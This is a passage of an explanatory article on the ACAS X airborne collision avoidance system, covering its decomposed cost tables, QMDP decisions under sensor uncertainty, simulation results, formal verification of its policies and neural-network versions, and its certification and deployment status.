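Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoided this by assuming that advisories affect only vertical motion. They could then compute two smaller tables:

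- J_k(v, a) is the expected cost of action a in vertical state v if the aircraft will come within 500 feet horizontally in exactly k seconds.
- D_k(u) is the probability that this will happen in exactly k seconds, given the horizontal state u.

In flight, the system combines them to estimate the cost of each action:

J(v, u, a) = Σ D_k(u) · J_k(v, a), summed over k.

Another term accounts for the possibility that the aircraft will not come that close within the period the tables cover. Together, the two tables take up about 500 megabytes.

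The result is only approximately optimal because each J_k is computed as if k were certain for the rest of the encounter, but k remains uncertain until the aircraft meet. When there are several intruders, the system makes a separate calculation for each and combines the results, because adding variables for every intruder would make the table grow exponentially.

### Using the table with uncertain sensors

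The sensors measure the intruder's distance, bearing and altitude with some error. Every second, the system uses the new measurements to update a probability distribution b over the possible states. It then takes the action with the lowest average cost,

Σ b(s) · J(s, a), summed over the states s.

Suppose the aircraft have a 60% probability of passing safely and a 40% probability of being on a collision course. Staying silent has a cost of 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, while an alert has a cost of 0.01 in the first and 0.02 in the second. The average cost is 0.2 for silence and 0.014 for an alert, so the system alerts the pilot, whereas a system that considered only the most likely state would stay silent.

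This method, known as QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty about the state will disappear by the next decision. It therefore never chooses an action to learn more about the state, and it works poorly on problems where doing so would help. But it is fast, and the system needs less than a millisecond for each decision.

### Simulated encounters

To test a policy, engineers use an encounter model, which generates random but plausible pairs of flight paths. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used a simple one with random accelerations and a more realistic one based on nine months of radar data. In the second test, they used the policy from the basic model with a simple estimate of the time to closest approach. The results below are per million encounters:

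| Encounter model | Policy | Near collisions | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random accelerations | TCAS | 101 | 994,640 |
| Random accelerations | Computed | 2 | 540,113 |
| Radar data | TCAS | 11,300 | 929,000 |
| Radar data | Computed | 875 | 932,000 |
| Radar data | Computed, robust version | 295 | 963,000 |

The robust version solves a small robust MDP that assumes the worst of three models at each step. The models differ in how strongly the aircraft accelerate at random. The robust version reduced near collisions by two-thirds with about 3% more alerts, even though the radar-based encounters did not follow any of the three models.

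The 2012 prototype also did better than TCAS in most simulations. With TCAS, the probability of a near collision was 9.0% of what it would have been without any system, and with ACAS X it was 4.8%. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall. On approaches to parallel runways, however, it issued 38% more advisories than TCAS, because the developers' optimisation model did not include such approaches.

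Six rounds of tuning produced the prototype. In each round, the developers ran the simulations, experts assessed the results, and the team changed the logic to address the experts' concerns. *ACAS X*, a project page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, reports billions of simulated flight hours.

### Model checking and proofs

Simulation samples only some of the possible encounters, but once the policy is fixed, a program can analyse every state in the grid model. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed the probability of a near collision from each of the 8.7 million states in eight seconds. Simulating encounters from every state would have taken 17 years, even at one minute per state. When they repeated the calculation with stronger random accelerations than the policy was designed for, the region of dangerous states grew gradually. Because this analysis uses the same kind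 of grid as the optimisation, it may miss errors that the grid causes.

In 2014, Christian von Essen and Dimitra Giannakopoulou applied probabilistic model checking and synthesis to ACAS X. They found existing tools unsuitable for this, so they built VeriCA, which can both compute and check policies. In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016), Genin, Schmidt and colleagues also used model checking to evaluate the safety and operational suitability of ACAS X.

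In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues described an encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, and used a theorem prover to establish when an advisory prevents a near collision. Their approach needs neither a grid nor probabilities.

For example, suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and the system advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. After five seconds, the pilot responds by accelerating upward at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches the required rate 3.1 seconds later, after climbing 39 feet, and takes another 2.4 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder. The advisory therefore works if it comes at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft meet.

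Jeannin and colleagues proved general conditions of this kind, including some for encounters where the system changes its advisory. They assumed that the pilot complies and that the intruder flies straight. They then checked the advisories of the then-current version of ACAS X against these conditions and found states in which the advisory did not satisfy them. The developers could examine these states individually, whereas random simulation might never have reached them.

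### Compressing the table into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns. An early prototype needed a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In 2016, Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the costs in the table. The best-known set has 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time interval. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs, for a total of 13,305 parameters. At 4 bytes per parameter, all 45 fit in 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size.

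The networks performed about as well as the table in simulation, but they only approximate it. Small errors can change which action has the lowest cost, and no simulation can cover every input. A proof about the table would therefore not apply to the networks.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a method for checking the networks themselves. Each unit computes a number z and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we know which units have a positive z, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can check it. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider, but Reluplex fixes the sign of a unit's z only when it has to, so it rules out many combinations at once.

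One property they checked was that a network never recommends "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They proved most of the properties they tested, but found an input that violated one. The networks have since become a standard benchmark for verification tools, and the best tools can now prove or disprove most of these properties within two minutes.

Such properties concern a single decision, but a collision results from a series of decisions. In 2019, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer showed how to check entire encounters by computing every position the aircraft could reach. They proved that some networks modelled on ACAS X are safe as long as the aircraft's movements stay within set limits.

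In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed entire encounters with the 45 networks and found collisions, even with perfect sensors, immediate responses and an intruder flying straight. The result shows that a network can pass many checks on individual decisions and still steer an aircraft into a collision. It does not show that ACAS Xu is unsafe, because the networks came from an early prototype and not from certified equipment.

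### Whether ACAS X is safe by construction

The optimisation that produces the ACAS X policy from an MDP minimises a weighted sum of collisions and alerts. It does not limit the probability of a collision, so ACAS X is not safe by construction.

The developers controlled this probability only by choosing the weights. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied the cost of an alert from 0 to 1, simulated the resulting policies and plotted safety against the frequency of alerts. An engineer can then pick the policy with the fewest alerts among those that are safe enough. This is a sensible design method, but the evidence that the chosen policy is safe enough comes from the simulations.

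An engineer could instead add a limit on the collision probability to the optimisation, or calculate the probability for the finished policy, as in the eight-second check. Either would give a guarantee for the grid model. Extending it to continuous flight would also require bounds on the errors from the grid, the separate treatment of horizontal motion and the QMDP method. No policy can guarantee that collisions never happen in this model, because the random accelerations have no upper limit.

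### Standards and deployment

ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, is the furthest along. The FAA's equipment standard for it took effect in February 2020, but *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) reports that no manufacturer had applied for certification under it by September 2023. A revised standard was then under review. The FAA stopped accepting new applications under the TCAS II standard in March 2022, and US operating rules allowed airlines to use either system.

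European rules were stricter. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) explains that they required one specific version of the TCAS logic, which excluded aircraft with ACAS X. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025), turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers must now have either that version or ACAS Xa, so airlines can keep their existing equipment.

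ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, attracted attention after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports an FAA official's testimony that a prototype in the helicopter would have warned its crew of the traffic 73 seconds before the collision. Neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa would have told the airliner's pilots to climb or descend, because both suppress such advisories at low altitude.

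In January 2026, the NTSB (2026), which investigates US transport accidents, described ACAS Xr as still under development. In its simulations, equipping the helicopter with a prototype reduced the risk of a near collision by more than half. The NTSB recommended that the ACAS Xr standard be completed and that the FAA then require the system on all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports.
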